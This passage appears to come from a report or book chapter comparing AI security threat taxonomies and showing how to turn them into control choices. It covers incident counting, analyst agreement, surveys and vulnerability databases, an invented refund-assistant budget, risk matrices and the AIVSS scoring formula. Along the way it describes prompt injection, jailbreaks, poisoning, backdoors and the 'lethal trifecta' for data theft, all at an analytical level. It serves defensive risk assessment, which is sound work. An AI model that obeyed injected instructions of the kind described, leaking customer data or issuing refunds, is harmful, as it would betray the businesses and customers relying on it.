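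Incident counts are hard to convert between schemes that divide attacks differently. Suppose an analyst using the Japanese guide has 12 cases of attribute inference, 10 of model inversion and 8 of data reconstruction. All three correspond to NIST's identifier for reconstruction, so the NIST count is 30. An analyst who starts with the 30 NIST cases would have to reread the records to recover the three separate counts.

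Crosswalks from attacks to controls can also overstate coverage. Cisco matches direct prompt injection to three of the AIUC-1 requirements for AI agents: independent testing, detection of malicious input, and real-time filtering. A company that only filters input has met one of the three. If its crosswalk has a single yes-or-no column, the company could wrongly record direct prompt injection as fully covered.

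New editions can also introduce errors into a crosswalk. A slide from Cisco's *Securing your AI installs using AI Defense* (2025) gives model denial of service as the fourth entry on the LLM list, as in the first edition, and takes most of the other entries from the second. It therefore includes both denial of service and its replacement, unbounded consumption, but leaves out data and model poisoning. A crosswalk built from that slide would have no entry for the poisoned model's backdoor.

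Packt's *AI threat taxonomy mapping*, part of a book for practitioners, reports that most of its threats match those in the previous edition of NIST's taxonomy one to one, and attributes this to consensus. It also notes that NIST's taxonomy is more detailed and divides attacks into subcategories. Two schemes can use the same broad names, such as "evasion", and still divide the attacks under them differently.

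### Cisco's combined scheme

Several groups have tried to replace these schemes with a single one. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, December 2025) presents a scheme with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Separate lists cover 22 supply chain threats and 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. Chang told Axios that "we just found the existing frameworks to be insufficient" (*Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI*, 2025).

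The main addition is 25 categories of harmful content, including hate speech, self-harm and unauthorised medical advice. The team chose them after reviewing research, public datasets, standards and existing content filters. The report combines these categories with attacks because an attacker may use a jailbreak to obtain such content. All 25 are counted among the 112 subtechniques, or 22% of the total. This makes the number of attack methods look larger than it is, since hate speech, for example, is something a model produces and not a way of attacking it.

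The scheme has a place for five of the six test cases. The stolen password fits "credential theft", which NIST leaves out, and the email fits both indirect prompt injection and data exfiltration through an agent's tools. The road sign is harder to place because the objective called "adversarial evasion" covers attacks that adapt to a particular model or environment. The sign fits better under "image manipulation", part of goal hijacking.

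OpenAI's agents don't fit the scheme by Chang and colleagues because its objectives are all goals of an attacker. They planned to add a separate taxonomy for agents soon after the report. They call their scheme "the most comprehensive AI threat taxonomy to date", but its published list has no entries for property inference or adversarial fine-tuning.

A table in Cisco's report rates Cisco's scheme and others on seven points, such as content safety and coverage of agents. Cisco's scheme gets "yes" on all seven, and no other scheme gets more than one "yes". The report discusses each scheme's strengths and weaknesses but gives no scoring rules, and some of the ratings are doubtful. ATLAS gets "no" for agents and tools, although MITRE had added techniques for agents three months before the report. OWASP gets "no" for attacks that combine text with images or sound, although Kiribuchi and colleagues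 say its 2025 LLM list covers such concerns.

The report also uses its codes inconsistently. Technique 1.3 is multi-agent prompt injection in the main text but goal manipulation in the appendix. The second objective is data theft in one passage and jailbreaking in the appendix. The appendix or the current online version is a better source than the main text for mapping the codes to other taxonomies.

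Cisco has a commercial interest in the scheme. Axios reported that the company was mapping its security product, AI Defense, to the new taxonomy, and Cisco's public web page, *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, appears under that product. If buyers use Cisco's categories as their checklist, its product will probably do well in comparisons. Buyers may also benefit, because the page saves them some matching by linking the categories to NIST, ATLAS and OWASP's current lists for language models and for agents.

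### A scheme for estimating losses, and a narrower one for testing

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) combines schemes to help companies estimate their financial losses. It groups threats from 47 sources published since 2018 into nine domains with 53 sub-threats. The domains include biases, unreliable outputs and drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes. The taxonomy links each domain to types of loss, such as legal penalties or damage to reputation.

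The taxonomy would mainly benefit auditors, insurers and managers who have to set money aside for accidents. It is free to reuse, and it covers failures that involve no attacker better than NIST does. But none of its 53 sub-threats describes an agent that exceeds its task, so OpenAI's agents have no obvious place in it either.

Huwyler tested the taxonomy on 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025 and classified all of them, including 81 under misuse, 36 under unreliable outputs and 7 under supply chain. This shows that every incident fit at least one category, but a scheme with a single catch-all category would also pass that test. It doesn't show that each incident fit only one category. A poisoned model, for example, could go under poisoning, which includes "tainted open-source models", or under supply chain, which includes a "compromised pre-trained model".

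*InjectLab* (Howard, 2025) covers only attacks made through prompts. It has six tactics and 19 techniques, and each technique has a test file containing an attack prompt, a safe answer and an unsafe one. Of the six test cases, only the email is clearly within its scope, but a tester can try a technique within minutes by pasting the prompt into a chatbot. The 25 harmful content categories in Cisco's scheme would need much more work before anyone could test them, and Chang and colleagues list standard tests as a future goal.

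### Whether two analysts would agree

Counts of incidents also depend on whether different people would classify the same incident the same way. Huwyler, the sole author of his paper, does not report a second person's classifications. The method Kiribuchi and colleagues describe has no step in which two people match attacks independently, and Chang and colleagues don't report such a check for their scheme.

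A simple percentage of agreement would be misleading for Huwyler's incidents because so many belong to one domain. Suppose two people assigned domains at random but used each one as often as he did. They would both choose misuse about 37% of the time (0.61 × 0.61) and both choose unreliable outputs about 7% (0.27 × 0.27). Including the smaller domains, they would agree on about 45% of incidents by chance.

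Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two analysts agreed on 80% of the incidents, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.64. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The individual disagreements would help improve a scheme more than the score would. If one analyst kept choosing poisoning where the other chose supply chain, the author could merge the two domains or add a rule for downloaded models. The sample would need enough difficult cases to reveal these problems. Only 7 of Huwyler's 133 incidents concerned the supply chain, so even if two analysts disagreed on all of them, overall agreement could still be about 95%.

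## How votes, incident records and literature shape a list

People who compile security lists have four main sources: published attacks, expert votes, vulnerability databases and reports of harm. Each makes some risks look more common than they are and hides others. For example, Huwyler's incident counts could mislead even if two analysts agreed on all 133 incidents, because unreported incidents would still be missing.

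### How the web Top 10 uses data and votes

OWASP's list for ordinary web applications draws on far more test data than its lists for machine learning. For the 2025 edition, contributors supplied results for more than 2.8 million applications, according to OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). The results use the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of software weakness types. For each type, contributors gave the number of applications they tested in a year and the number in which they found the weakness at least once.

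An application with 4,000 instances of a weakness counts the same as one with four. Automated tools record every instance, while human testers tend to record a weakness once, so a count of instances would have depended on whether tools or people did the testing.

OWASP sorted 248 types of weakness into ten categories. It combined their prevalence with average scores for how easily attackers can exploit them and how much technical damage they do. The scores come from CVE records, the public entries for individual software vulnerabilities. Prevalence alone would have produced a different order. Broken access control ranks first, although it affected 3.73% of applications on average, slightly less than the 3.80% affected by cryptographic failures, which rank fourth.

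A weakness can't appear in the data until somebody has worked out how to test for it and built the test into a tool, which can take years. OWASP therefore takes only eight categories from the data and uses a survey of practitioners to choose the other two. The survey had 221 respondents, according to longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*.

The two survey choices appear to be supply chain failures and logging and alerting failures, though OWASP does not label them as such. Supply chain failures had the fewest occurrences in the data but the highest average scores for exploitability and impact. OWASP expects logging failures to always be underrepresented in the data, presumably because a scanner outside a system can't tell whether anyone reads the alerts.

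Votes therefore fill gaps in the web list's data, whereas in the 2026 list for language models they carried three quarters of the weight.

### Why most attacks on models are hard to count

A scanner can test a website for SQL injection by submitting part of a database command through a form and checking the response. The test takes seconds, works on many sites and usually gives a clear result.

Most attacks on machine learning have no such test. To test the bank's fraud model for evasion, the tester has to know which payments are fraudulent and which details a thief could change. A test for membership inference needs a list of real training records, and a test for a backdoor has to find a trigger that only the attacker knows. A model might also withstand 100 attempts and fail on the next, so any figure for the share of models vulnerable to evasion has to specify the number of attempts.

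Testing for prompt injection is easier to automate, since tools can send thousands of prepared prompts to a chatbot. But the chatbot's responses vary, and tools can't use them to measure how much damage a successful injection would do.

### Published attacks and the gradient argument

The research literature over-represents new attacks that researchers can test on public data, and under-represents crude tricks and attacks on the software around a model. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argued that this imbalance has separated research from practice. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning it found at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 78 considered only deep learning. A gradient shows how much a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, so an attacker who can calculate it knows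 which changes to make.

In slides from February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues gave two pieces of evidence that attackers use simpler methods. The first is that they searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. The second is the phishing study described earlier, although the slides give about 9,000 uncertain samples instead of 4,600. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data, and a small subset of the rest used the simple tricks.

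They also pointed out that a model is usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones block high-volume attacks, such as those that rely on many queries. Few events reach the deep learning models in the last layer, and the system's response combines the results of several layers and arrives after a delay. An attacker therefore gets little of the feedback that many published attacks need.

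The other part of the argument is that attackers will choose the working method that takes the least effort. Researchers usually measure effort in queries, which leaves out human time. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their own expertise.

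The evidence is suggestive but incomplete, as Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged on a closing slide: "We cannot prove it (yet)". News reports of fraud rarely explain how the criminal chose the input, so the lack of gradient attacks in an incident database is weak evidence that criminals don't use them. The phishing data are better, but they include only pages that left the detector uncertain, so they would miss a well-optimised page that the detector confidently accepted.

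*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this argument to network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can't normally query. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit for these detectors.

The main reply is that defenders need to prepare for attacks before they become common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. It reports successful attacks on seven of nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. An attack that takes an expert weeks to develop may also become easy to repeat once somebody publishes a tool for it. When OWASP's volunteers first put prompt injection at the top of their list in 2023, the list's leader considered the risks purely theoretical,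 so a list based only on incidents would have warned developers later.

Apruzzese and colleagues have the better case when the goal is to rank this year's risks, because a bank gains little from stopping a difficult attack while an easier one still works. The reply matters more for products that are hard to change after release, such as a car's vision model. The literature is useful for deciding which attacks to include in a list, but it is a poor guide to their order.

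### What practitioners fear and what they have seen

Votes tend to over-count familiar threats and under-count ones that voters have not encountered. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) describes the survey of 28 organisations that Microsoft cited when it released its threat matrix. At each organisation, the researchers interviewed the developer in charge of the models and the person in charge of security. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten worked in cybersecurity.

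Each organisation chose the one attack that would affect it most. Poisoning received ten votes, model theft six, model inversion and backdoors four each, membership inference three, and adversarial examples two. (These add up to 29 votes, although there were only 28 organisations.) No organisation chose attacks on the supply chain or on software dependencies.

The result is weak evidence of how often these attacks happen, since only 5 of the 28 organisations claimed a working knowledge of the subject. Kumar and colleagues suggested that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post abuse. Respondents may also have split their votes between "backdoored ML" and "attacking the ML supply chain", which were separate options with the same paper as their example. The often repeated claim that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools is also doubtful,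 because the figure in the detailed results is 22 of the 25 that answered.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had experienced and attacks they feared. Their anonymous questionnaire had 32 questions and included a made-up threat as a check. Respondents reported real cases of evasion and poisoning, but ordinary security problems, such as poor access control and botnets, seemed to worry them more.

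Survey respondents who said they knew about attacks on machine learning rated individual attacks as more worrying. Volunteers on an AI security project probably know more than most practitioners, so their votes may overstate the industry's concern. The survey may have a similar bias, because nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined to take part, saying they knew too little, had not met the topic or did not find it relevant.

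A second survey relied less on opinion because it asked practitioners how their systems worked. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) collected answers from 271 practitioners between April and July 2023, and 201 of them completed all 43 questions. The paper compares the answers with the access that published attacks require.

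| Attack | Access an outsider needs | Respondents whose systems allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | The model and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Inputs, without access to the model | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |

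The low figures for poisoning and backdoors leave out indirect routes, such as public data and downloaded models. About 48% of respondents fine-tuned models from outside suppliers.

All six attacks were possible in some systems, but researchers often assumed too much access. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, but at most about 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources. In 8 of 11 papers on black-box evasion, the attack needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. The query comparison exaggerates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems with a higher limit or none, which about 24% of respondents had.

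These surveys are now mainly of historical interest, because the 2023 survey left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT and all three came before companies began to use agents widely. Their findings still circulate, however, and *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites earlier work for the claim that research concentrates on evasion while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft.

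A newer survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), asks people whether they have encountered a security issue related to machine learning during a project and how severe it was. The wording doesn't distinguish attacks from accidents, so the answers can't show how often attacks occur.

Company policies provide more recent evidence of what the industry takes seriously. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied how 264 AI vendors handle reports of security flaws. They found that 36% had no public way to report one and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Of the policies that mentioned model extraction, 9 of 10 accepted reports of it, compared with 3 of 11 for jailbreaks and 1 of 7 for hallucinations (false statements by a model). Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's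 own session and may be impossible to prevent completely.

### What vulnerability databases count

A researcher has little reason to report a jailbreak to a vendor that won't accept the report, so the flaw may never reach a public database. Vulnerability databases under-count problems that have no software patch, such as jailbreaks, and over-count flaws in code that many people examine.

The largest recent count comes from the security company Trend Micro. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues searched 330,239 CVE records with a keyword filter and used a language model to check the matches. They found 6,086 AI-related vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2025. Of these, 2,130 were from 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024, while CVE records as a whole grew by 17.9%.

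"AI-related" is a broad label here. About 51% of the records concern graphics processors and other hardware, including Nvidia drivers. A memory error in such a driver can affect someone who only plays games. The "AI model security" category has 876 records, but it covers the software that runs models, so that number isn't a count of evasion or poisoning attacks.

Girnus and colleagues do not give a total for ordinary software flaws, but their breakdown suggests there are many. Only 664 of the 6,086 records had a CWE type, so the type is unknown for the other 89%. The most common type was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run a malicious script, with 62 records. Code injection had 45 and unsafe loading of stored data had 38. The ten most common types are all familiar from other software and together account for 319 records, or 48% of those with a type.

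The trend partly reflects how hard researchers look for flaws, so a rise in reports does not necessarily show more interest from attackers. The count rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021 because Google audited TensorFlow, its machine learning software, and Girnus and colleagues call that spike artificial. They interpret the recent shift towards flaws in language-model applications as a sign that attackers are targeting AI systems as they go into production. But they also expect more findings in 2026 because a hacking contest added a category for AI infrastructure.

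Counting only flaws that attackers have used ties a ranking to real attacks, but it can leave too few records to rank reliably. MITRE's 2025 ranking of the most dangerous types of software weakness is based on 39,080 CVE records (*2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology*, 2025). For a separate ranking, MITRE (2025) used only known exploited vulnerabilities. The weakness in 11th place had only four records, and a single extra record could change the order, so MITRE published only a top ten.

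### Reports of harm

Databases of harm over-count visible failures that interest journalists and under-count attacks that victims do not notice or prefer to hide. For example, a chatbot's offensive answer can easily make the news, but model extraction rarely does. Piao and colleagues examined 320 incidents involving 47 AI vendors and found that most concerned content safety, whereas vendors' policies and academic papers focused on technical flaws.

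The totals also depend on whether reports or incidents are counted. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), the AI Incident Database had 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents in March 2026. That is an average of about four reports per incident, so counting reports would give extra weight to the incidents that received the most coverage. Contributors also record the type of harm or cause inconsistently, which makes it harder to separate attacks from accidents.

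Other databases use different definitions. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities in AVID, compared with Trend Micro's 6,086. AVID's scheme includes bias and poor performance, which most CVE records do not cover. Krawczyk and colleagues also repeat a count of 500 attacks from a dataset named after MITRE ATLAS, although ATLAS itself had only 57 case studies in May 2026.

*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an open dataset that maps its entries to OWASP's lists and ATLAS, has the broadest definition of an incident. It includes real breaches, published vulnerabilities, laboratory demonstrations and red-team findings, as well as an entry for each test in garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses. These entries can help readers decide what to test, but counting them all would give a scanner's test the same weight as a theft of customer data. The dataset's category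 field can help separate them.

### Who supplies the votes and the data

Many of the people who know most about these risks work for companies that sell protection against them. The 2025 web Top 10 names 12 organisations that contributed data, including Veracode, Semgrep and Contrast Security, which sell tools for finding software flaws. Several other contributors are anonymous, so readers cannot judge their interests. In its account of its method, OWASP includes no rule on conflicts of interest and does not explain whether sponsors have any influence.

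Vendors can bias a list even when they vote sincerely. Staff at a company whose product checks software packages see supply chain problems every day, so they may vote for those risks. Excluding vendors would remove this bias, but it would also remove much of the voters' knowledge.

Some projects have rules that limit the effect of individual interests. In 2010, when MITRE still ranked software weaknesses by vote, participants rated 41 candidates for prevalence and importance. MITRE (2010) let each participant rate at most four as "Critical", so that no one could exaggerate every risk. This limit was the main source of disagreement. For the 2025 ranking, MITRE shared its data for review with the organisations that assign CVE numbers. These include software vendors, which know their own products but may also want flaws in them to look less serious.

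*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* explicitly allows contributors to add incidents that they discovered or reported first, provided they link to the original account. The link makes the source easier to check, but a company with a large research team could still fill the dataset with the kind of attack its product blocks.

OWASP could test for such effects in its language-model vote by recording where voters work and recalculating the ranking without votes from vendors' employees. Suppose 150 of 300 voters put prompt injection first, including all 60 who worked for companies that sell protection against it. Without those 60 voters, its share would fall from 50% to 37.5%. If another risk then ranked first, readers would know that prompt injection had led only because of the vendors' votes.

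## From a list to a choice of security controls

Leaving out vendors' votes might change the order of a list, but a company would still have to decide which controls to pay for. A published ranking can't include the price of a control or the losses it would prevent in a particular system. OWASP's AI Exchange, a guide to threats and controls, sets out a procedure for this decision.

Take an online shop that runs a support assistant on a language model hosted by a supplier. The assistant reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can issue refunds.

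### The AI Exchange procedure

The team first decides which threats apply by answering questions about the system. The table gives the main questions and the shop's answers.

| Question | The shop's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model generative, and can outsiders give it input? | Yes, customers write to it | Consider direct prompt injection |
| Does the system put untrusted content into the prompt? | Yes, emails and attachments | Consider indirect prompt injection |
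| Who trains the model? | The supplier | Consider a poisoned model from the supplier |
| Who runs the model? | The supplier | The supplier has to prevent tampering with the running model |
| Does the system add stored data to the prompt? | Yes, orders and refund rules | Consider tampering with that data, and leaks of it |
| Does the model classify things? | No | Evasion drops out |
| Can the model trigger actions? | Yes, refunds | The impact of a successful attack rises |
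| Is the input sensitive? | Yes, names and addresses | Consider leaks of input |
| Does the model write text? | Yes, on a web page | Consider malicious scripts in the output |

Whatever its answers, every team has to consider overuse of the model. If the shop later let the assistant judge photographs of damaged goods, it would have to consider evasion again, because a customer could send a doctored photograph.

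Answering these questions can rule out threats that a list ranks highly. For example, OWASP says a company can ignore model inversion if its training data aren't sensitive. It adds that companies often defend against threats that don't matter to them.

For data theft through an injected instruction, OWASP looks for three conditions, together known as the "lethal trifecta": the attacker can manipulate the model, the model can reach sensitive data, and the model can send data where the attacker will see it. The theft fails if any of these is missing. The shop's assistant meets all three, since it replies to whoever is writing to it. Nobody can reliably remove the first condition, and without the third the assistant couldn't answer customers, so the shop has to limit which sensitive data the assistant can reach.

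Next, the team estimates likelihood and impact. OWASP lists seven things to consider for likelihood: the attacker's access, motive, resources and risk of getting caught, the number of potential attackers, the system's susceptibility, and data on incidents and attempts. Only the last depends on incident records, which are incomplete. The shop can judge most of the others itself. Any customer can try to talk the assistant into a refund, the motive is money, and the attack needs no special equipment. The risk of getting caught depends on whether refunds always go back to the card used for the purchase.

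The team then chooses a treatment for each risk from the options the bank had: controls, insurance, acceptance, or not using the model for the task. OWASP classes insurance as a transfer of risk, along with transfer learning and federated learning. The last two are doubtful examples, because they are ways of training a model and the company that uses the model still bears the harm.

After that, the team settles who is responsible for each threat. With a hosted model, the supplier secures the model and the servers, while the shop secures its own application, prompts, stored data, tool permissions and monitoring. If a supplier won't explain how it handles a threat, the shop can accept the risk, add its own protection or find another supplier. It makes sense to do this before choosing treatments, since the shop can't mitigate a weakness inside a model it can't access.

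The team selects controls by weighing each one's cost against its effect and the size of the risk. OWASP advises starting with the highest risks and also prioritizing cheap, quick controls. The two can conflict, because the cheapest control may address the smallest risk.

Finally, someone at the company has to accept the remaining risk, and the team repeats the analysis as the system and the threats change.

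### An invented budget for the refund assistant

All the figures in this example are invented. The team estimates three yearly losses by multiplying how often something happens by what it costs.

- Injected refunds: 300 a year at 200 dollars each, or 60,000 dollars.
- Leaked customer records: a 5% chance each year of a leak that costs 2 million dollars, or 100,000 dollars.
- Runaway usage: two episodes a year at 10,000 dollars each, or 20,000 dollars.

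The assistant's operator is considering four controls. A spending cap stops the assistant when its bill reaches a set amount. A refund limit sends larger refunds to a member of staff. Record-level access control lets the assistant open only the records of the customer it is talking to. An input filter is meant to recognise and block injected instructions.

| Control | Yearly cost | Yearly saving | Saving per dollar |
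|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | 2,000 | 18,000 (90% of runaway usage) | 9.0 |
| Refund limit | 10,000 | 48,000 (80% of injected refunds) | 4.8 |
| Record-level access control | 50,000 | 70,000 (70% of leaked records) | 1.4 |
| Input filter | 40,000 | 34,000 (40% of injected refunds and 10% of leaked records) | 0.85 |

The first three controls each save more than they cost. Together they cost 62,000 dollars a year and cut expected losses from 180,000 to 44,000.

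The filter costs more than it saves even on its own, and it saves less once the other controls are in place. The remaining losses are then 12,000 dollars from injected refunds and 30,000 from leaked records. If the filter still stops 40% of the refund losses and 10% of the record losses, it saves 4,800 plus 3,000, or 7,800 dollars, and costs 40,000. A team that assessed each control separately would overstate the filter's savings more than fourfold.

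This order of purchase is the reverse of OWASP's ranking. The 2026 list for language models puts prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second, excessive agency third and unbounded consumption sixth. An organization that worked down the list and bought the most obvious control for each entry would start with the filter and finish with the spending cap. The two orders could match if the figures were different, so the example doesn't show that OWASP's ranking is wrong. OWASP ranks risks, and a large risk may have no good control at a reasonable price. The result does fit OWASP's advice to limit the damage a fooled model can do.

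Ranking by saving per dollar can also fail when the budget is fixed. With 60,000 dollars, the shop would buy the cap and the refund limit, which together save 66,000, and then be 2,000 short of the price of access control. If it skipped the cap, it could afford the refund limit and access control, which together save 118,000. A team with only a few controls to choose from should compare the total savings of each combination it can afford.

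Some of these conclusions depend on the estimates much more than others. The filter would be worth buying last only if the losses from refunds and leaks were both about five times as large. Access control is a closer call, because it breaks even when the yearly chance of a leak is about 3.6%, not far below the estimate of 5%. The shop's own history would hardly help the team check that estimate, since the shop would have a 60% chance of going ten years without a leak if the yearly chance were 5%, and a 74% chance if it were 3%. But the team only has to decide whether the yearly chance is above or below 3.6%, which is easier than settling on an exact figure.

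Expected losses also leave out some reasons to buy a control. In this calculation, a 5% chance of losing 2 million dollars counts the same as a certain loss of 100,000, though the first could bankrupt a small shop. Such a shop might buy access control even if the chance of a leak were only 3%, or insure against the leak. The law may require the shop to protect customers' records regardless of the saving. The filter might also prevent harm not counted in the three losses, such as a newspaper story about an assistant that insulted a customer.

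### The trouble with scoring risks from 1 to 5

Teams without even rough figures often rate likelihood and impact on a scale, such as 1 to 5, and multiply the two or look up the result in a coloured grid called a risk matrix or heat map. These scales are ordinal, meaning they give an order but not distances, so a 4 is more than a 2 but not necessarily twice as much.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that grids that rate risks by likelihood and impact can place a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a likelihood score of 2 means a 1% to 10% chance per year, a likelihood score of 3 means 10% to 50%, and an impact score of 3 means a loss of 100,000 to 1 million dollars. A risk with an 11% chance of costing 110,000 dollars scores 3 × 3 = 9, while one with a 9% chance of costing 900,000 dollars scores 2 × 3 = 6. Their expected annual losses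 are 12,100 and 81,000 dollars, so the risk with the lower score is almost seven times as large.

Risks with the same score can also differ greatly. On this scale, expected losses within the first risk's cell range from 10,000 to 500,000 dollars. Cox estimated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. They do worst when likely events cause small losses and unlikely events cause large ones, as with runaway usage and leaked records. Cox found that in such cases matrices can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

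Cox also argued that companies can't use these categories to allocate money well. A score of 9 for leaked records doesn't show what access control would cost or how far it would reduce the risk.

Huwyler makes a similar complaint about matrices and recommends simulation instead. A program draws a frequency and a cost for each risk from ranges of plausible values, adds up the losses for the year, and repeats this many times. The company can then see, for example, the loss it would exceed in only one simulated year out of 20. But for most attacks on models, the ranges will still have to come from expert judgement.

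More elaborate scores have the same weakness. In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) propose a score that starts from likelihood times impact, then adjusts for regulation, technical exposure, place of use and remaining risk. If likelihood and impact are only ranks, these adjustments can't turn them into measurements.

There is still a reasonable case for simple scales. The shop's 5% was a guess, and writing it as 100,000 dollars a year can make it look like a measurement. A team can rate 30 risks in an afternoon, and people who cannot agree on a percentage may agree that one event is much more likely than another. OWASP values heat maps for explaining risks to management. Cox himself recommended using matrices with caution and clearly explaining the judgements behind them, rather than banning them.

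Scales work best for identifying risks that are obviously tiny or obviously serious, because the kind of errors Cox described matter less when two risks differ by a factor of a thousand. Dollar estimates are worth the effort when the decision on an expensive control depends on them, as it does for access control in the shop's case. The shop can approve a 2,000-dollar spending cap without a careful estimate.

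### AIVSS, a severity score for agents

OWASP has also developed AIVSS, a system for scoring flaws in agents. According to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026), version 0.8 was released on 19 March as a joint publication with the AI Exchange and AIUC-1, a set of requirements for AI agents.

The calculation starts from a flaw's score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate severity from 0 to 10. OWASP then adds an "uplift" for what the agent is able to do:

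uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

To get the factor sum, the assessor scores ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds the scores. The features include the agent's autonomy, tools, memory and ability to change its own code. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated it, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical.

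Suppose the refund assistant has a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0 that researchers have demonstrated. The assistant scores 1 each for issuing refunds without approval and acting on ordinary language. It scores 0.5 each for its tools, its use of context, its variable behaviour, its incomplete logs and its memory within a conversation, and 0 for the other three features. The factor sum is 4.5, so the uplift is 4 × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 1.7. This raises the flaw's score to 7.7 and its rating from "medium" to "high".

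Now suppose a member of staff has to approve every refund. The autonomy score falls to 0, the factor sum to 3.5 and the total to 7.4, before any adjustment for mitigations. This change could stop most of the injected refunds, but the flaw is still rated "high", so a team that looked only at the severity band would see no benefit.

OWASP warns that the scores are ordinal, so users should not average them and should treat scores within one band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equivalent. This is good advice, but the formula is inconsistent with it. It subtracts and multiplies CVSS scores, and it adds up the ten features as if "partial" were exactly half of "full" and self-modification mattered as much as memory. The bands are also a problem because they separate a flaw at 6.9 from one at 7.0 but group 7.0 with 8.9.

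The multiplier gives little weight to likelihood. OWASP sets it almost as high for a demonstrated flaw as for one under attack, reasoning that attackers can quickly turn a published demonstration into a working attack. That may be true of prompt injection, which needs only text, but the score then measures severity much more than risk. The score can help a team decide which flaw to fix first, but it can't replace the dollar figures in the shop's budget.

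AIVSS connects risks to controls by mapping its ten core risks to the AIUC-1 requirements. It also maps them to the agentic Top 10, but the two OWASP lists prioritize risks differently. AIVSS lists its risks from most to least severe, as judged by experts, and puts "agent goal and instruction manipulation" last, while the closest entry in the agentic Top 10, "agent goal hijack", is first on that list.

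OWASP's AIVSS team is also working on decision trees, in which the answers to a few questions lead directly to an action. These trees would avoid the arithmetic, though somebody would still have to decide which action each branch leads to.

### Catalogues of controls

A team that knows which risks matter still needs to find suitable controls. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, publishes a catalogue of controls called the AI Controls Matrix. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) reported the release of version 1.1 in June.

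*AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) lists 247 control objectives in 18 domains. Most extend ordinary cloud security. One domain, Model Security, has 13 controls against problems such as poisoned models and theft of parameters. For each control, a spreadsheet gives the threats it addresses, the stage of a system's life it applies to and who should own it. The guidance distinguishes model providers, application providers, cloud providers and customers, among others, so an organization can set aside the controls its supplier is responsible for.

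The CSA maps the matrix to five other frameworks, though OWASP's lists aren't among them. For the EU AI Act, Bregkou reports no gap for 20% of the controls, a partial gap for 45% and a full gap for 34%. These percentages measure how much of the matrix the Act covers, so a company can't tell from them how much of the Act it satisfies by using the matrix.

Crosswalks can also contradict each other. Cisco matches direct prompt injection to three AIUC-1 requirements, but Bregkou lists the matrix's control against prompt injection among seven AI-specific additions that go beyond AIUC-1. The two may have used different versions, or Bregkou may have required a closer match. Either way, the crosswalk a company relied on would determine whether it recorded the risk as covered or as a gap.

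NIST has not yet finished its own link between attacks and controls. Its general catalogue, SP 800-53, contains security controls for any information system, and an overlay adapts a selection of them to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* (2025) lists the attack taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues as directly related to the project. The overlays could therefore provide a set of suggested controls for each type of system, which the taxonomy lacks.

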